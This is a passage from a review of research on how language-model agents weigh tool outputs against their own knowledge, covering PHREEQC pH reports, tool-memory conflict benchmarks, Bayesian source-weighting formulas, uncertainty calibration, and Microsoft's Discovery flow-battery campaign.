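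Agents can also have PHREEQC write chosen quantities to a second file, with more digits. In one run, the report gave the pH as 2.751 and the second file gave it as 2.75065. The answer options included both 2.750 and 2.751. GPT-5.1 read only the second file, cut off the last two digits instead of rounding, and chose 2.750.

Disregarding the report was a habit. When the report came as a file, GPT-5.4 never opened it in 42% of runs, GPT-5.1 in 53% and GPT-5.2 in 60%, compared with about 10% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. In cases where rounding would give the right option and cutting off digits would give a wrong one, GPT-5.2 chose the wrong one 26 times out of 35, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so once out of 35.

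PHREEQC always gives the same output for the same input, so the researchers could rerun all 11,007 simulations that the agents had set up and find the step that caused each wrong answer. GPT-5.2 computed the right value at similar rates, in 65.0% of runs with the pasted report and 62.5% with the file. But once it had seen the right value, it gave the right answer 95.3% of the time with the pasted report and only 82.4% with the file. In a stricter test, the researchers stopped GPT-5.2's runs after the first successful simulation and continued each one from that point under both arrangements. Accuracy was 71.2% with the pasted report and 61.8% with the file.

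Telling the agents to round correctly didn't help. GPT-5.2 still left the report unopened in 55% of runs and chose the cut-off value in 17 of 25 cases. It helped to tell them that the report was the authoritative source and that they should not answer from their own files. GPT-5.2 then always opened the report, gave the right answer 98.8% of the time once it had seen the value, and was about as accurate as it had been with pasted reports.

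A difference of 0.001 in pH would rarely matter to a chemist, and the size of the loss depends on answer options that differ only in the last digit. If truncated values count as correct, most of GPT-5.2's loss disappears, but GPT-5.1 still loses 8.5 points. Some agents had filled their own files with a different quantity, such as the logarithm of an activity (an effective concentration), and answered from that, an error that could matter in real work.

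Agents also stop reading too early. *Agents Don't Paginate* (Petrova, Mazniak and State, 2026) found that agents in the logs it analysed never asked for the second part of a tool response that the software had cut short, although they could have. They went straight on to their next step.

Agents may not use a result even after reading it. Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026), in *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, tested agents in environments that contained ready-made solutions. On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, agents came across the solution in 79% to 81% of runs and used it in only 37% to 50% of those cases. On AppWorld, a set of tasks in simulated apps, agents saw documentation for a command that "returns the complete solution to this task" in more than 90% of attempts but used the command in fewer than 7%. Some agents may have held back because using the solution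 looked like cheating, so these figures are weaker evidence than cases of agents ignoring a measurement would be.

### A familiar ligand and a better one

Familiarity can also influence which results an agent collects. In *LLM Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty in Biochemical Domains*, Akke, Yang and colleagues (2026) had five models choose experiments for seven problems in chemistry and biology. In one, the models looked for the best conditions for a palladium-catalysed reaction among 1,728 combinations of base, solvent, concentration, temperature and ligand (a molecule that binds to the metal and changes how it behaves). They chose five combinations in each of ten rounds and received the results from a table of existing measurements.

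The best ligand was CgMe-PPh, which had only 13 hits on Google Scholar, against 2,600 for X-Phos, a popular ligand for related reactions. The researchers ran the task in three versions. One used the real names, one replaced the names with generic labels such as "ligand_1" but kept the chemical descriptions, and one disguised all the chemistry as a choice among things like cars and trees. The table shows the percentage of GPT-5.4's selections that went to each ligand.

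| What the model saw | CgMe-PPh (best) | X-Phos (familiar) |
|---|---|---|
| Real names | 5.6 | 63.3 |
| Generic labels | 22.3 | not reported |
| Disguised task | 48.5 | 12.3 |

With the real names, GPT-5.4 chose the best ligand less often than the 8.3% expected from a random choice among the twelve ligands. It mentioned X-Phos in 96.7% of rounds and CgMe-PPh in 22.7%. In some rounds it described CgMe-PPh as a promising candidate but didn't test it. Qwen3.5 also chose the best ligand less often with the real names (12.7%) than in the disguised task (33.9%). The other three models showed no clear effect. GPT-5.4 and Qwen3.5 kept avoiding the best ligand when they could consult a statistical model as a tool.

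GPT-5.4 mostly failed to obtain results for the best ligand, rather than rejecting them. Across all the tasks, Akke and colleagues found that the models overreacted to new data. The models also tended to choose experiments similar to those already in the conversation, so a model that starts with X-Phos gets mostly X-Phos results, responds to them and learns little about other ligands. An agent that chooses its own tool calls can miss correct information in the same way. Similarly, models' predictions of reaction yields tend to follow general expectation.

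### Measuring both mistakes in one test

An agent that copied every tool result would get a perfect score on the tool tasks in ToolFailBench, where the tool is always right, and the worst possible score on the altered results in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, which are always wrong. Three models were tested on both.

| Model | Clean tool use, ToolFailBench | Ignored results, ToolFailBench | Adopted false search results | Adopted false summaries | Adopted false code results |
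|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 79.1 | 5.5 | 72.0 | 23.9 | 48.8 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 78.1 | 2.7 | 66.0 | 22.5 | 20.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 75.8 | 4.3 | 61.4 | 49.0 | 48.4 |

GPT-5.4-mini has the best total on ToolFailBench and the worst record with false search results, and the reverse is true of DeepSeek-V4-Flash. However, the differences on ToolFailBench are within sampling error, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash did worst with false summaries. How much a model trusts tools can't explain the whole pattern. Of the three models, GPT-5.4-mini ignored the most correct results and adopted the most false search results, so it may be poor at telling them apart in some fields.

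The two tests can also score the same behaviour in opposite ways. If a tool returns a drug dose that contradicts what the model remembers, and the model answers from memory, ToolFailBench scores this as ignoring the result, but a fault-injection test that shows the model the same text scores it as a correct rejection.

Varlamov, Zinnatullin and colleagues (2026), in *MemToC*, built a test that a model can't pass by always trusting the tool or always trusting itself. They criticise the tool-memory conflict study for using conflicts that arise on their own, so that nobody knows in advance which source is right. For 542 factual questions, they first recorded each model's answer without a tool, then supplied a correct result, a wrong one of the same type, an error message or nothing. The model should keep its own answer if only that is right, switch if only the tool's is right, and report the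 disagreement and decline to answer if neither is.

Four instruction-tuned models with 7 to 9 billion parameters kept a right answer in only 6.5% to 17.1% of cases when a tool result wrongly contradicted it. When their own answer was wrong and the tool result was correct, they followed the result in 86.0% to 93.1% of cases and did not follow it in about 7% to 14%. These small models disregarded a correct result much less often than they gave up a right answer after seeing a wrong one.

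The test also shows the price of making a model more sceptical. The table gives the change in percentage points after three interventions.

| Intervention | Keeps its right answer against a wrong tool | Follows a right tool against its wrong answer | Declines to answer after an error message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, warned that the tool may be unreliable | +13 | −7 | −61 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, told to judge which source is more likely right | +32 | −9 | −54 |
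| Mistral-7B, trained further on examples of the right choice | +41.8 | −27.6 | −57.7 |

If *w* is the share of these conflicts in which the tool is the wrong one, *g* the gain in the first column of figures and *l* the loss in the second, accuracy improves only when *wg* > (1 − *w*)*l*, which means

*w* > *l* / (*g* + *l*).

The warning does more good than harm only if the tool is wrong in more than 35% of conflicts. The threshold is 22% for the instruction to judge and 40% for the extra training of Mistral-7B. In a test made up entirely of wrong results, all three would look like large improvements. Varlamov and colleagues therefore count an intervention as successful only if the model keeps more of its right answers and its use of correct results does not detectably fall. Extra training met this standard for Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B but not for Qwen2.5-7B or Mistral-7B.

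The models' rankings also changed with the wording of the instructions. Qwen2.5-7B was the best of the four at keeping right answers under one wording and the worst under another, although the questions and tool results were the same. A single-prompt comparison may therefore reflect the choice of prompt more than differences between the models.

Because MemToC supplies the tool result, it can't detect skipped calls or unopened reports. A fuller test would let the agent make its own calls, include questions that need no tool, and record what the agent received and read, as the PHREEQC researchers did. It would also mix right and wrong results on the same questions and report separately how often the agent accepts wrong results and rejects right ones, so that developers could weigh the two mistakes by how often their own tools fail. Some correct results should be surprising, as in ToolFailBench,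 because otherwise an agent could get a perfect score by rejecting everything it didn't expect.

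## Deciding whether to trust the predictor or the model's own knowledge

Suppose a solubility predictor returns a logS of −4 and the model's own estimate is −2. The right choice depends on how often each source is correct for similar compounds, so the agent shouldn't always defer to the predictor or always distrust it. If it has even rough figures for those two rates, it can decide with a short calculation.

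### When the tool and the model disagree

Let *t* be the probability that the tool is right on inputs of this kind, and *m* the probability that the model is right without it. If the two make their mistakes independently, there are four cases.

| | Model right | Model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Tool right** | *tm* | *t*(1 − *m*) |
| **Tool wrong** | *m*(1 − *t*) | (1 − *t*)(1 − *m*) |

When both are right, they agree. If two wrong answers rarely coincide, the other three cells are all disagreements, and their probabilities add up to 1 − *tm*. After a disagreement, the tool is therefore right with probability

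*t*(1 − *m*) / (1 − *tm*),

and the model is right with probability *m*(1 − *t*) / (1 − *tm*). In the remaining cases both are wrong. The table works this out for a model that is right 85% of the time, paired with a predictor inside and outside its validity domain.

| | Inside the domain, *t* = 0.95 | Outside the domain, *t* = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| How often they disagree | 19% | 49% |
| Tool right after a disagreement | 74% | 18% |
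| Model right after a disagreement | 22% | 69% |
| Neither right | 4% | 12% |

When the model and the tool disagree, the better bet is whichever is more accurate on this kind of input, because *t*(1 − *m*) is larger than *m*(1 − *t*) exactly when *t* is larger than *m*. If a model that is right 85% of the time always overruled a tool that is right 95% of the time, it would be wrong in nearly four out of five disagreements.

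A predictor's published accuracy is an average, so the predictor may be much less accurate on some inputs. For example, a predictor that is right 98.9% of the time on nine tenths of its inputs and 60% of the time on the rest is right 95% of the time overall. An agent that always followed it would be wrong on 5% of inputs, but if the agent could answer the remaining tenth from its own knowledge with 85% accuracy, using the predictor only for the other nine tenths would reduce its errors to 2.5%.

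Disagreement between the model and the predictor is also evidence that the input is outside the predictor's domain. In this example, a tenth of the inputs are outside the domain, but they account for a quarter of the disagreements. An agent that notices a disagreement should therefore raise its estimate of the chance that the input is outside the domain from 10% to about 25%.

### When the errors are shared or follow a pattern

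The tool and the model may have learned from the same published measurements, including their mistakes. In the extreme case, the model repeats all the tool's errors. With *t* = 0.95 and *m* = 0.85, both are then right on 85% of inputs, both give the same wrong answer on 5%, and they disagree on the remaining 10%, where the tool is always right.

Agreement, however, becomes weaker evidence when the tool's and the model's errors overlap. When the two agree, they are wrong in 5 of 90 cases (5.6%), compared with less than 1% if their errors were independent. An agent that treats its own matching estimate as confirmation will therefore be overconfident. The rule for disagreements still holds, because whenever *t* exceeds *m*, the tool is right alone more often than the model is, no matter how their errors overlap.

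In *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, Kawada and Kellis (2026) tested the effect of overlapping errors in more than ten million trials with twelve models. Wrong suggestions lowered a model's accuracy more steeply when they matched mistakes the model was already likely to make than when they were random errors at the same rate. They also found that the same evidence can help a weaker model and harm a stronger one, as the rule predicts when the source's accuracy lies between theirs.

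The particular wrong value matters too. In Kawada and Kellis's example, a calculator returns 137 for 4 × 28 + 15, which is 127. The last digit is right, so a quick check of that digit can't catch the error. Their version of Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, takes such patterns into account. Let *q* be the probability that the model gave to each answer before it saw the tool result. The odds that the tool's value *v* is correct, against the model's value *y*, are

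[*q*(*v*) / *q*(*y*)] × *t* / [(1 − *t*)*ν*],

where *ν* is the share of the tool's errors that would come out as exactly *v* if *y* were the truth.

Suppose the model gives 85% to its own answer and spreads the other 15% evenly over 100 alternatives. If the tool's errors are also spread evenly over those 100 values, *ν* is 0.01 and the odds are about 3.4 to 1 for the tool, matching the 74% and 22% in the table. Now suppose half of the tool's errors are lost minus signs, and the tool returns +0.8 where the model expects −0.8. Then *ν* is 0.5 and the odds are about 15 to 1 for the model, even though the tool is still right 95% of the time, because this result looks like the tool's most common error.

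### Combining two numbers

When the answers are measurements, the agent can average them instead of choosing one. If each estimate has a random error of known size, the most accurate average weights each estimate by the inverse of its variance, 1/σ², where σ is its standard deviation.

Suppose the predictor returns 5.0 ± 0.2 and the model estimates 4.0 ± 0.5. The weights are 1/0.04 = 25 and 1/0.25 = 4, so the combined value is

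(25 × 5.0 + 4 × 4.0) / 29 ≈ 4.86,

with a standard deviation of 1/√29 ≈ 0.19. If the predictor's real error on this input is 1.0, its weight should be 1, and the combined value is (5.0 + 16.0) / 5 = 4.2, with a standard deviation of 0.45.

An agent that kept the wrong weights would do worse than one that ignored the predictor. It calculated a typical error of 0.19 for its estimate of 4.86, but the actual typical error would be about 0.87, compared with 0.5 for the model's own estimate. This matters because error bars tend to be least reliable on unfamiliar inputs.

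Shared errors reduce the value of the weaker estimate. When the correlation between the two errors reaches the ratio of the smaller standard deviation to the larger, here 0.2/0.5 = 0.4, the best weight for the weaker estimate is zero. If two estimates rely on the same data, their errors can easily be that correlated.

Averaging also assumes that both estimates are roughly right. If the predictor returned −2 because someone mixed up the units, and the truth is −4, the average will be wrong. A gap much larger than the two error bars can explain suggests a gross error in one source, and the agent should choose between the sources or look for a third. In the example above, the gap of 1.0 is about 1.9 times its expected standard deviation of 0.54, which is unusual but could happen by chance.

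Psychologists use the same formula as a benchmark for how people combine sight and touch. *Emergent Bayesian Behaviour and Optimal Cue Combination in LLMs* (2025) applied it to language models. GPT-5 Mini's estimates were accurate overall, but it gave too much weight to its unreliable image input. Llama-4 Maverick did better than the formula, which is possible because the formula is optimal only among simple weighted averages. A model that is accurate on each source separately may still combine them poorly.

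### Estimating how accurate each source is

Both rules need error rates for this kind of input. *Maximizing LLM Utility While Managing LLM Fallibility* (2026) advises developers to measure each source on each type of input by the same criterion, and to check a model's confidence on inputs like those it will receive in use. Results from before a model update should count for less. The solubility agent would need separate records for categories such as salts, small neutral molecules and large flexible ones.

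Laboratory measurements are expensive, and some systems estimate reliability without them. *CauTion* (2026) combines a language model with several algorithms that work out which variables in a dataset cause which others. Where the algorithms agree, it treats their answer as correct and scores the language model against it. It scores each algorithm by how well it matches the others, and uses these scores to weight the votes on disputed cases. However, if all the algorithms made the same mistake, the system would treat it as correct.

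The model could also state its own uncertainty. Busch, Tacke and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Know When They Are Wrong About Molecules?*, asked seven recent models, including Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, to predict molecular properties and give a standard deviation for each prediction. Each prompt contained 30 to about 1,000 measured examples. Three of the four datasets, covering lipophilicity (how readily a molecule dissolves in fat rather than water) and potency against two enzymes, showed no sign of having been memorised by the models.

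With 30 examples, Sonnet 5.5 was more accurate than all eight conventional methods trained on the same molecules. Its typical error for lipophilicity was 0.60 log units, compared with 1.17 for TabPFN, a strong general-purpose predictor. Its advantage shrank as the number of examples grew.

The stated uncertainties were less useful. Their rank correlation with the actual errors was mostly between 0.2 and 0.4 and never above 0.46, where 1 would be a perfect ranking. The conventional methods' uncertainties were about as weakly correlated with their errors. On one of the enzyme datasets, with at least 60 examples in the prompt, keeping only the half of the predictions a model was most certain about cut its typical error by 16% to 32% for the median language model and by 33% to 51% for TabPFN.

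The fourth dataset, ESOL, contains aqueous solubilities, and six of the seven models had memorised part of it. Sonnet 5.5's typical error there was about 0.3 log units whether it saw 30 examples or 976, while TabPFN's fell from 0.97 to 0.51 over the same range. For a compound in ESOL, the language model's memory is therefore a better source than a conventional predictor trained on the rest of the collection. It is unclear how far that advantage extends to new compounds.

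Sonnet 5.5's error bars only partly reflected whether it was remembering a value or estimating it. Its actual errors were 0.42 times the stated size on compounds that at least one model could recall, and 1.27 times the stated size on compounds that none could. An agent that weighted the model's answers by these error bars would give them less than a fifth of the weight it should on the recalled compounds, and about 1.6 times as much as it should on the others.

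In *System Switch* (2026), a fast model passed its least confident 30% of decisions to a slower model that reasons at length. How much this helped depended on how well the fast model's confidence separated its right decisions from its wrong ones, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For a fast model that scored 0.89, accuracy was 15 points higher than when it passed on the same number of decisions at random. For two others that scored about 0.6, choosing by confidence was no better than choosing at random.

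### How models weigh the evidence

Knowing the right error rates helps a model only if it uses them. Kawada and Kellis measured how much of a model's initial preference survives after it reads a suggested answer. They express this as a weight, which acts as an exponent on the model's prior odds. A model that follows Bayes' rule has a weight of 1 and keeps its full prior odds. In arithmetic, the nine models they measured had weights between 0.20 and 0.65. A model that is 90% sure of its own answer, or 9 to 1, therefore behaves as though it were between 61% and 81% sure before it takes the tool's result into account.

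The weight on the model's own knowledge was higher when the same suggestion came from a user instead of a tool. This fits *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, in which models resisted wrong calculations from users more than those from tools.

Models can also misjudge when they need help. *Nudgeability* (2026) offered models a free tool that was always right. They still answered many questions without it, and 11% to 45% of those answers were to problems they had failed without help.

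*Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts* (2026) asked models to bet on the stronger of two predictors, a human expert and an algorithm. Each was stronger half the time, but the models favoured the algorithm. The more advanced model in each family chose better. A specialist predictor is also an algorithm, so models could trust it more than its record justifies because of that label alone.

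One current model does very well when the reliabilities are stated. *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?* (Chu and Huang, 2026) tests seven models in 324 scenarios, in each of which a model works with an unreliable partner over three rounds. The rules state how likely the partner is to fail and what each action costs, so the best choice can be calculated exactly. GPT-5.6 Sol made the best choice in all three rounds in 96.9% of scenarios. The other six models did so in 56.5% to 81.5%.

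The models' most common fault was unnecessary testing. In 32 scenarios where the best choice was not to test the partner, Gemini 3.8 Flash bought a test in 26 and Claude Sonnet 5 in 29. In one scenario, six of the seven models bought a test that cost 0.30 and reduced the expected later cost by only 0.046. Across all models, 61 of the 108 unnecessary tests could not have reduced later costs.

The value of a check follows from the disagreement formula. If the tool is right in 74% of conflicts, an agent that follows it is wrong in the other 26%, so a check that always finds the truth is worth running if it costs less than 26% of the damage from a wrong answer. When the tool and the model agree and their errors are independent, the same check is worth almost nothing. Real agents face a harder problem than the models in this test, because nobody tells them how often their tools fail.

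### A predictor that the agent copied

The paper-sorting agent that Wang and Vemuri tested in June 2026 almost always copied the answer of its predictor, a graph neural network. The disagreement rule makes some of that copying look more reasonable.

They compared three versions of the agent on the same papers. One could call the predictor, another could look up the subjects of neighbouring papers (those linked by citations), and the third had only the paper's title and abstract. The table shows the percentage of correct answers with Qwen2.5-7B, grouped by how many of a paper's neighbours share its subject. The "best of three" column counts a paper as correct if any version got it right, and the last column gives the results of a simple rule for choosing between the predictor and the lookup.

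| Neighbours with the same subject | With predictor | With lookup | Text only | Best of three | Simple rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 30% | 29 | 13 | 16 | 41 | 18 |
| 30% to 70% | 44 | 40 | 20 | 62 | 41 |
| 70% or more | 71 | 81 | 42 | 93 | 83 |

The predictor beat the agent's own reading of the text in every group. With only that information, the agent should have followed the predictor in every conflict, and it nearly always did. Two other small models, Mistral-7B and OLMo-2-7B, deferred less and did worse. They agreed with a shared predictor on 53% and 60% of papers, respectively, and were right on 32% and 36%, while the predictor alone was right on 49%.

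The agent lacked a way to recognise the exceptions. In the last group, the lookup was ten points more accurate than the predictor. But the agent with the predictor couldn't call the lookup, so part of the gap reflects which tools the researchers supplied. That agent could have asked for the anomaly score but usually didn't.

Larger models lost at least as much from copying the predictor as smaller ones. In the last group, the gap between the agent and the best of three grew from 12 points for the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 to 22 for the 7-billion-parameter version. The predictor's accuracy is fixed, so an agent that copies it doesn't get more accurate as its own model improves.

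Wang and Vemuri then tried a simple rule for choosing between sources automatically. It used the lookup when most of a paper's labelled neighbours had the same subject, and the predictor otherwise. Accuracy rose 12 points in the last group, about half the possible gain, but fell 11 points in the first and 3 in the second. Overall accuracy fell from 48.1% to 47.5%. An early trial on a single random sample had shown a gain of 7 points, but this disappeared over five samples.

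A trained rule that used four signals, including the predictor's confidence, reached 49.6%. Accuracy was 65.6% when an answer counted as correct if any of the three versions got it right. The researchers estimated that no rule based on those four signals could recover more than about a third of the difference. A better rule would need better information, such as the content of the neighbouring papers. Some of the remaining two thirds is luck, since three versions that guess have three chances to hit the right answer.

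On a second dataset, of Wikipedia articles on computer science, agreement was 96% to 100%. For articles with few similar neighbours, the lookup scored 38% and the predictor 25%. For articles with many, the lookup scored 85% and the predictor 96%. The pattern was the reverse on the scientific papers, so a rule tuned on one dataset would send cases to the wrong tool on the other.

The near-total copying may be specific to the small Qwen models. The prompt told the agents to call tools, so the experiment measures only what they did with a result, not whether they would have called a tool without being told to.

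### Famous materials and unfamiliar ones

In materials science, the model's own knowledge is sometimes the better source. In *AGAPI-Agents*, Lee, Ely and colleagues (2025) connected open models to materials databases, simulations and predictors. They compared GPT-OSS-20B's answers, with and without these tools, against experimental values, mostly for well-known materials.

| Property | Average error with tools, compared with none |
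|---|---|
| Dielectric constant (response to an electric field) | 46% smaller |
| Bulk modulus (resistance to compression) | 27% smaller |
| Band gap (energy needed to free an electron to carry current) | 40% larger |
| Maximum efficiency as a solar cell | 63% larger |
| Temperature at which a material becomes superconducting | more than 5 times as large |

Lee and colleagues traced the errors by comparing the experimental value, the database entry and the agent's answer for each material. The agent reported the database entry exactly for all 53 materials they could compare on band gap and all 21 on bulk modulus, so all of its error on these properties came from the database. The database values are calculated with density functional theory, which comes in several versions, and the standard ones underestimate band gaps. The average band gap error against experiment was 1.42 electronvolts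 (eV) with one version, 0.48 eV with a better one and 0.27 eV with a third, though the last figure covers only six materials.

The model may have read the experimental values in textbooks, so on well-known materials its *m* is high and the database's *t* is lower. The database's reliability also varies by type of material. With the better calculations, the average band-gap error was about 1 eV for oxides and halides and 0.33 eV for chalcogenides (compounds of sulphur, selenium or tellurium). An agent that used a single accuracy for the band-gap tool would trust it too much on oxides and halides and too little on chalcogenides.

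An agent that mixes database values with its own memory without a rule can be less accurate than the database alone. For the critical temperatures of 13 superconductors, the database entries were off by 3.38 kelvin on average. The agent sometimes reported a different number, which Lee and colleagues attribute to its memory, and its answers were off by 5.77 kelvin on average. They point out that remembered values are often better for famous superconductors such as magnesium diboride, for which the database gives 32.7 kelvin and experiments give about 39.

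The opposite is true for unfamiliar structures. Lee and colleagues built 57 crystals with defects, such as missing or substituted atoms, and 60 hypothetical compounds. Without tools, the model's band gaps were off by an average of 1.86 eV for the crystals with defects and 1.25 eV for the hypothetical compounds. Its guesses clustered around the textbook value for the original crystal, whatever the change. With tools, the average errors fell to 0.001 and 0.003 eV.

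Those tiny errors are weak evidence that the tool is accurate, because the researchers used the same predictor, ALIGNN, both as the agent's tool and as the source of the correct answer. They show that the agent passed the number on faithfully. ALIGNN could be outside its validity domain on a defective crystal. The test does show that the model's memory is a poor guide for such crystals, because the model mostly recited a value for a different material.

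Lee and colleagues propose that an agent should call a database when the database's expected error for that property is smaller than the model's. Their planned system would score whether the database covers the material, how far its entries for that property usually are from experimental values, and how consistent the model's answers are when it is asked several times. Consistency is the weakest of the three, because the model's guesses for the defective crystals also clustered, but around the wrong value.

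### Calling AlphaFold when the sequence match is weak

Some developers put a threshold in the agent's instructions to determine which source it uses. In *Federation Is Nearly Free, Reasoning Is Not*, Kapur, Boe and colleagues (2026) asked agents to identify what a protein does. Their detailed prompt told the agent to start with BLAST, which searches for known proteins with similar sequences. If the best match shared at least 70% of the protein's amino acids, the agent was to copy the match's recorded functions. Otherwise, it was to also call AlphaFold and use the confidence of the predicted structure to support or qualify its answer.

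Before answering, the agent can use the match percentage as a rough test of whether a protein is within the predictor's validity domain. Proteins with similar sequences usually do similar things, so a 95% match deserves more trust than a 45% match.

Claude Opus 4.8 was right 92.5% of the time with this prompt and 93.8% with a short one that only asked it to use the tools. An older, cheaper model, o4-mini, rose from 46.6% to 50.5%. The threshold made little difference because of how answers were scored. An answer counted as correct if it included at least one of the protein's official function codes. AlphaFold returns a structure, not a function, so calling it could not directly add a correct code.

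The agents' behaviour doesn't show a clear threshold either. With the detailed prompt, Opus rarely called AlphaFold, even though the average match was only 47% and 56% for two of the four species. Kapur and colleagues also trained a small controller without a language model, by trial and error, and it called AlphaFold for almost every protein. Its training rewarded confident structures as well as correct answers. The controller was right 87.6% of the time, gave the same answer on every repeat and needed no paid model calls.

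The controller did worse than Opus on proteins with weak matches, where a model may add something from memory. For the two bacterial species, the matches averaged 100% and 99%, so BLAST had probably found the proteins' own records, and the task was mostly a lookup. Testing whether routing to AlphaFold helps would require scoring something a structure can help predict, such as where another molecule binds.

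### A battery predictor that was a volt off

An agent with no record of a tool's accuracy has to build one as it works. *Closed-Loop Molecular Design with Calibrated Deference* (Cheng, Broadbent and colleagues, June 2026) describes how Microsoft's multi-agent system Discovery did this while designing a molecule for a flow battery, which stores energy in dissolved chemicals.

The battery's negative side needs a molecule that accepts electrons at a low voltage (its reduction potential) and gives them back cleanly. The researchers asked for derivatives of benzo[c]cinnoline, a molecule of three fused rings, with a reduction potential between −1.2 and −0.3 volts. Discovery had machine-learning predictors for potential and solubility, a score for ease of synthesis, a route planner that proposes how to make a molecule, and a literature search.

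The prompt also gave a reference value of about 0.7 volts, without a minus sign, for the measured potentials of related compounds. The closest published compound measures −0.76 volts, so someone had most likely dropped the sign.

In the first round, Discovery accepted the predictions and used them to rank candidates. In the second, it ran the predictor on the unmodified starting molecule and got −2.0 volts, while the prompt gave +0.7. It concluded that the absolute predictions were unreliable for this family of molecules. It kept ranking candidates by the predictions for a while, because related changes to the molecule shifted them in consistent directions. By the third round, it was keeping candidates based on solubility and ease of synthesis instead of potential, and it planned to measure potentials by experiment.

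The conclusion was right, though partly for the wrong reason. With the minus sign, the gap would have been about 1.3 volts, still too large to ignore. Discovery treated only the tool's value as suspect and accepted the prompt's number, but both were wrong by more than a volt. This is the "neither right" case in the disagreement table, and an agent can't identify it if it assumes that one of its two sources must be correct.

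Chemists later made and measured two of Discovery's compounds and three from ExLLM, an optimiser that uses a language model to propose molecules and a fixed score to select them.

| Compound | Predicted (volts) | Measured (volts) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published starting point | −1.60 | −0.762 | 0.84 |
| Discovery, first design | −2.04 | −0.895 | 1.15 |
| Discovery, revised design | −2.00 | −0.854 | 1.15 |
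| ExLLM, S1 | −1.87 | −0.774 | 1.10 |
| ExLLM, S2 | −1.84 | −0.794 | 1.05 |
| ExLLM, S3 | −1.70 | −0.987 | 0.71 |

For the first three compounds, the predictions were off by 0.8 to 1.15 volts but in the right order. Across all six, the order was wrong. S3 had the lowest measured potential but the fifth-lowest prediction. It has a modified ring system and didn't release its electrons cleanly, so its potential is harder to compare with the others. S1 and S2 were also swapped, but their predictions differed by only 0.03 volts.

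The predictor ranked the compounds in the right order but got the differences between them wrong. It put the first design 0.44 volts below the published compound, and the measured difference was 0.13. A developer with those two measurements could have fitted a straight line to them to correct later predictions. That line gives −0.88 volts for the revised design, which is within 0.03 of the measurement. It comes within 0.07 for S1 and S2 but is off by about 0.2 for S3. A few measurements can correct a miscalibrated predictor, but only for molecules similar to the ones measured.

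Dropping the potential from the criteria mattered because the predictor put both of Discovery's designs far outside the requested window, and a strict filter would have rejected them. For a later comparison with ExLLM, the researchers used a scoring function that gave its best score to a potential of −1.0 volts. On that function, the first design scores 0.12 out of 1 with its predicted potential and 0.98 with its measured one. An optimiser with a fixed score cannot disregard a prediction that looks wrong.

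The campaign is weaker evidence that Discovery's caution produced the 0.13-volt improvement. Before the system began to doubt the potentials, it had already picked the first design, mainly because that design's predicted solubility was much higher than the starting molecule's. Laboratory tests then showed that the compound released its electrons unevenly. None of the predictors covered this fault, which led to the revised design.

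Discovery used the solubility predictor more skilfully than ExLLM. The predictions were for neutral water, but the battery runs in strong alkali. Discovery added acidic groups, which become charged in alkali and help the molecule dissolve. Its two designs dissolved at 58 and 56 millimoles per litre, about three and four times their predictions, respectively. ExLLM's compounds relied on groups that help mainly in neutral or acidic water, and dissolved at less than 1 millimole per litre, below their predictions of 4 to 6. The prompt had warned Discovery about the mismatch in conditions, so it needed chemical knowledge to act on the warning but didn't have to discover the problem.

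Discovery missed a plainer error in another tool. For the first design, the route planner proposed a two-step synthesis starting from a quinoline, which has two fused rings instead of three, so the route could not have produced the target. The real synthesis took five steps. Discovery flagged possible side products and marked the route "proceed with caution".

The mistake affected the choice of molecule. Discovery had set aside two competitors because their proposed routes were longer than five steps, and it judged the first design the easiest to make based on a route to a different molecule. The prompt included a number to compare with the predicted potential but nothing to compare with the route, although drawings of the two ring systems would have been enough to catch the error. Cheng, Broadbent and colleagues acknowledge that Discovery also began to doubt the potentials only after several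 rounds, although it could have checked the predictor on this family of molecules first.

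## How well language models spot impossible values

Microsoft's Discovery agent probably knew enough about ring systems to reject the synthesis route for its battery molecule, but it didn't use that knowledge.

If a solubility predictor returns a logS of +3, an agent has to do three things to keep that value out of its answer. It has to know that a litre of solution can't hold 300 kilograms of a compound, think of this limit without being asked, and act on it, for instance by calling another predictor or telling the user that the value is impossible. A developer who adds a range check decides in advance what the limit is, when to apply it and what happens when a value exceeds it.

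Five studies from 2026 bear on these skills, covering written protocols, computer code, biological datasets, chemistry software and astrophysics calculations. None deliberately put an impossible number into a scientific tool's result and counted how many agents rejected it, so the evidence on tool results comes mostly from single runs.

### Knowing a limit and finding the violation

Tests on written protocols most clearly separate what models know from whether they use it. *PHYSDOX* (Liu, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on 683 plans for recording signals from the body, such as muscle activity or heartbeats. Experts had labelled 377 of the plans as fatally flawed, 74 as having a minor issue and 232 as valid.

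One plan put a 77 GHz radar behind a 5 mm aluminium plate. Waves of that frequency fade within about 0.0003 mm of aluminium, so the radar would detect nothing through the plate. Another plan sampled a muscle signal 500 times a second, although the signal contained frequencies up to 500 Hz. The sampling rate has to be more than twice the highest frequency, which here means more than 1,000 samples a second. At 500 samples a second, a 400 Hz component would appear as a false 100 Hz component.

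The models first had to label each protocol as valid, minor or fatal, then say which of twelve constraints a fatal protocol broke. Liu, Gu and colleagues scored the diagnosis once with the model told that the protocol was faulty, and once counting only the faulty protocols that the model had found by itself. The table gives the results with a plain prompt, as percentages of the 377 fatal protocols.

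| Model | Called it fatal | Named the right constraint when told of a fault | Found the fault and named the right constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 83.0 | 62.9 | 52.5 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 75.1 | 62.3 | 49.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 65.0 | 66.0 | 46.7 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 57.0 | 65.0 | 39.3 |
| MiMo v2.5 | 38.2 | 56.2 | 26.0 |
| MiMo v2.5 Pro | 37.7 | 65.5 | 27.6 |

Once told of a fault, the models named the right constraint 56% to 66% of the time, so they differed little in what they knew. They differed much more in how often they noticed a fault on their own, from 38% to 83%. GPT-5.5 had the highest rate, partly because it tended to call protocols fatal. Its labels were right 53.9% of the time, slightly less often than if it had called every protocol fatal (55.2%).

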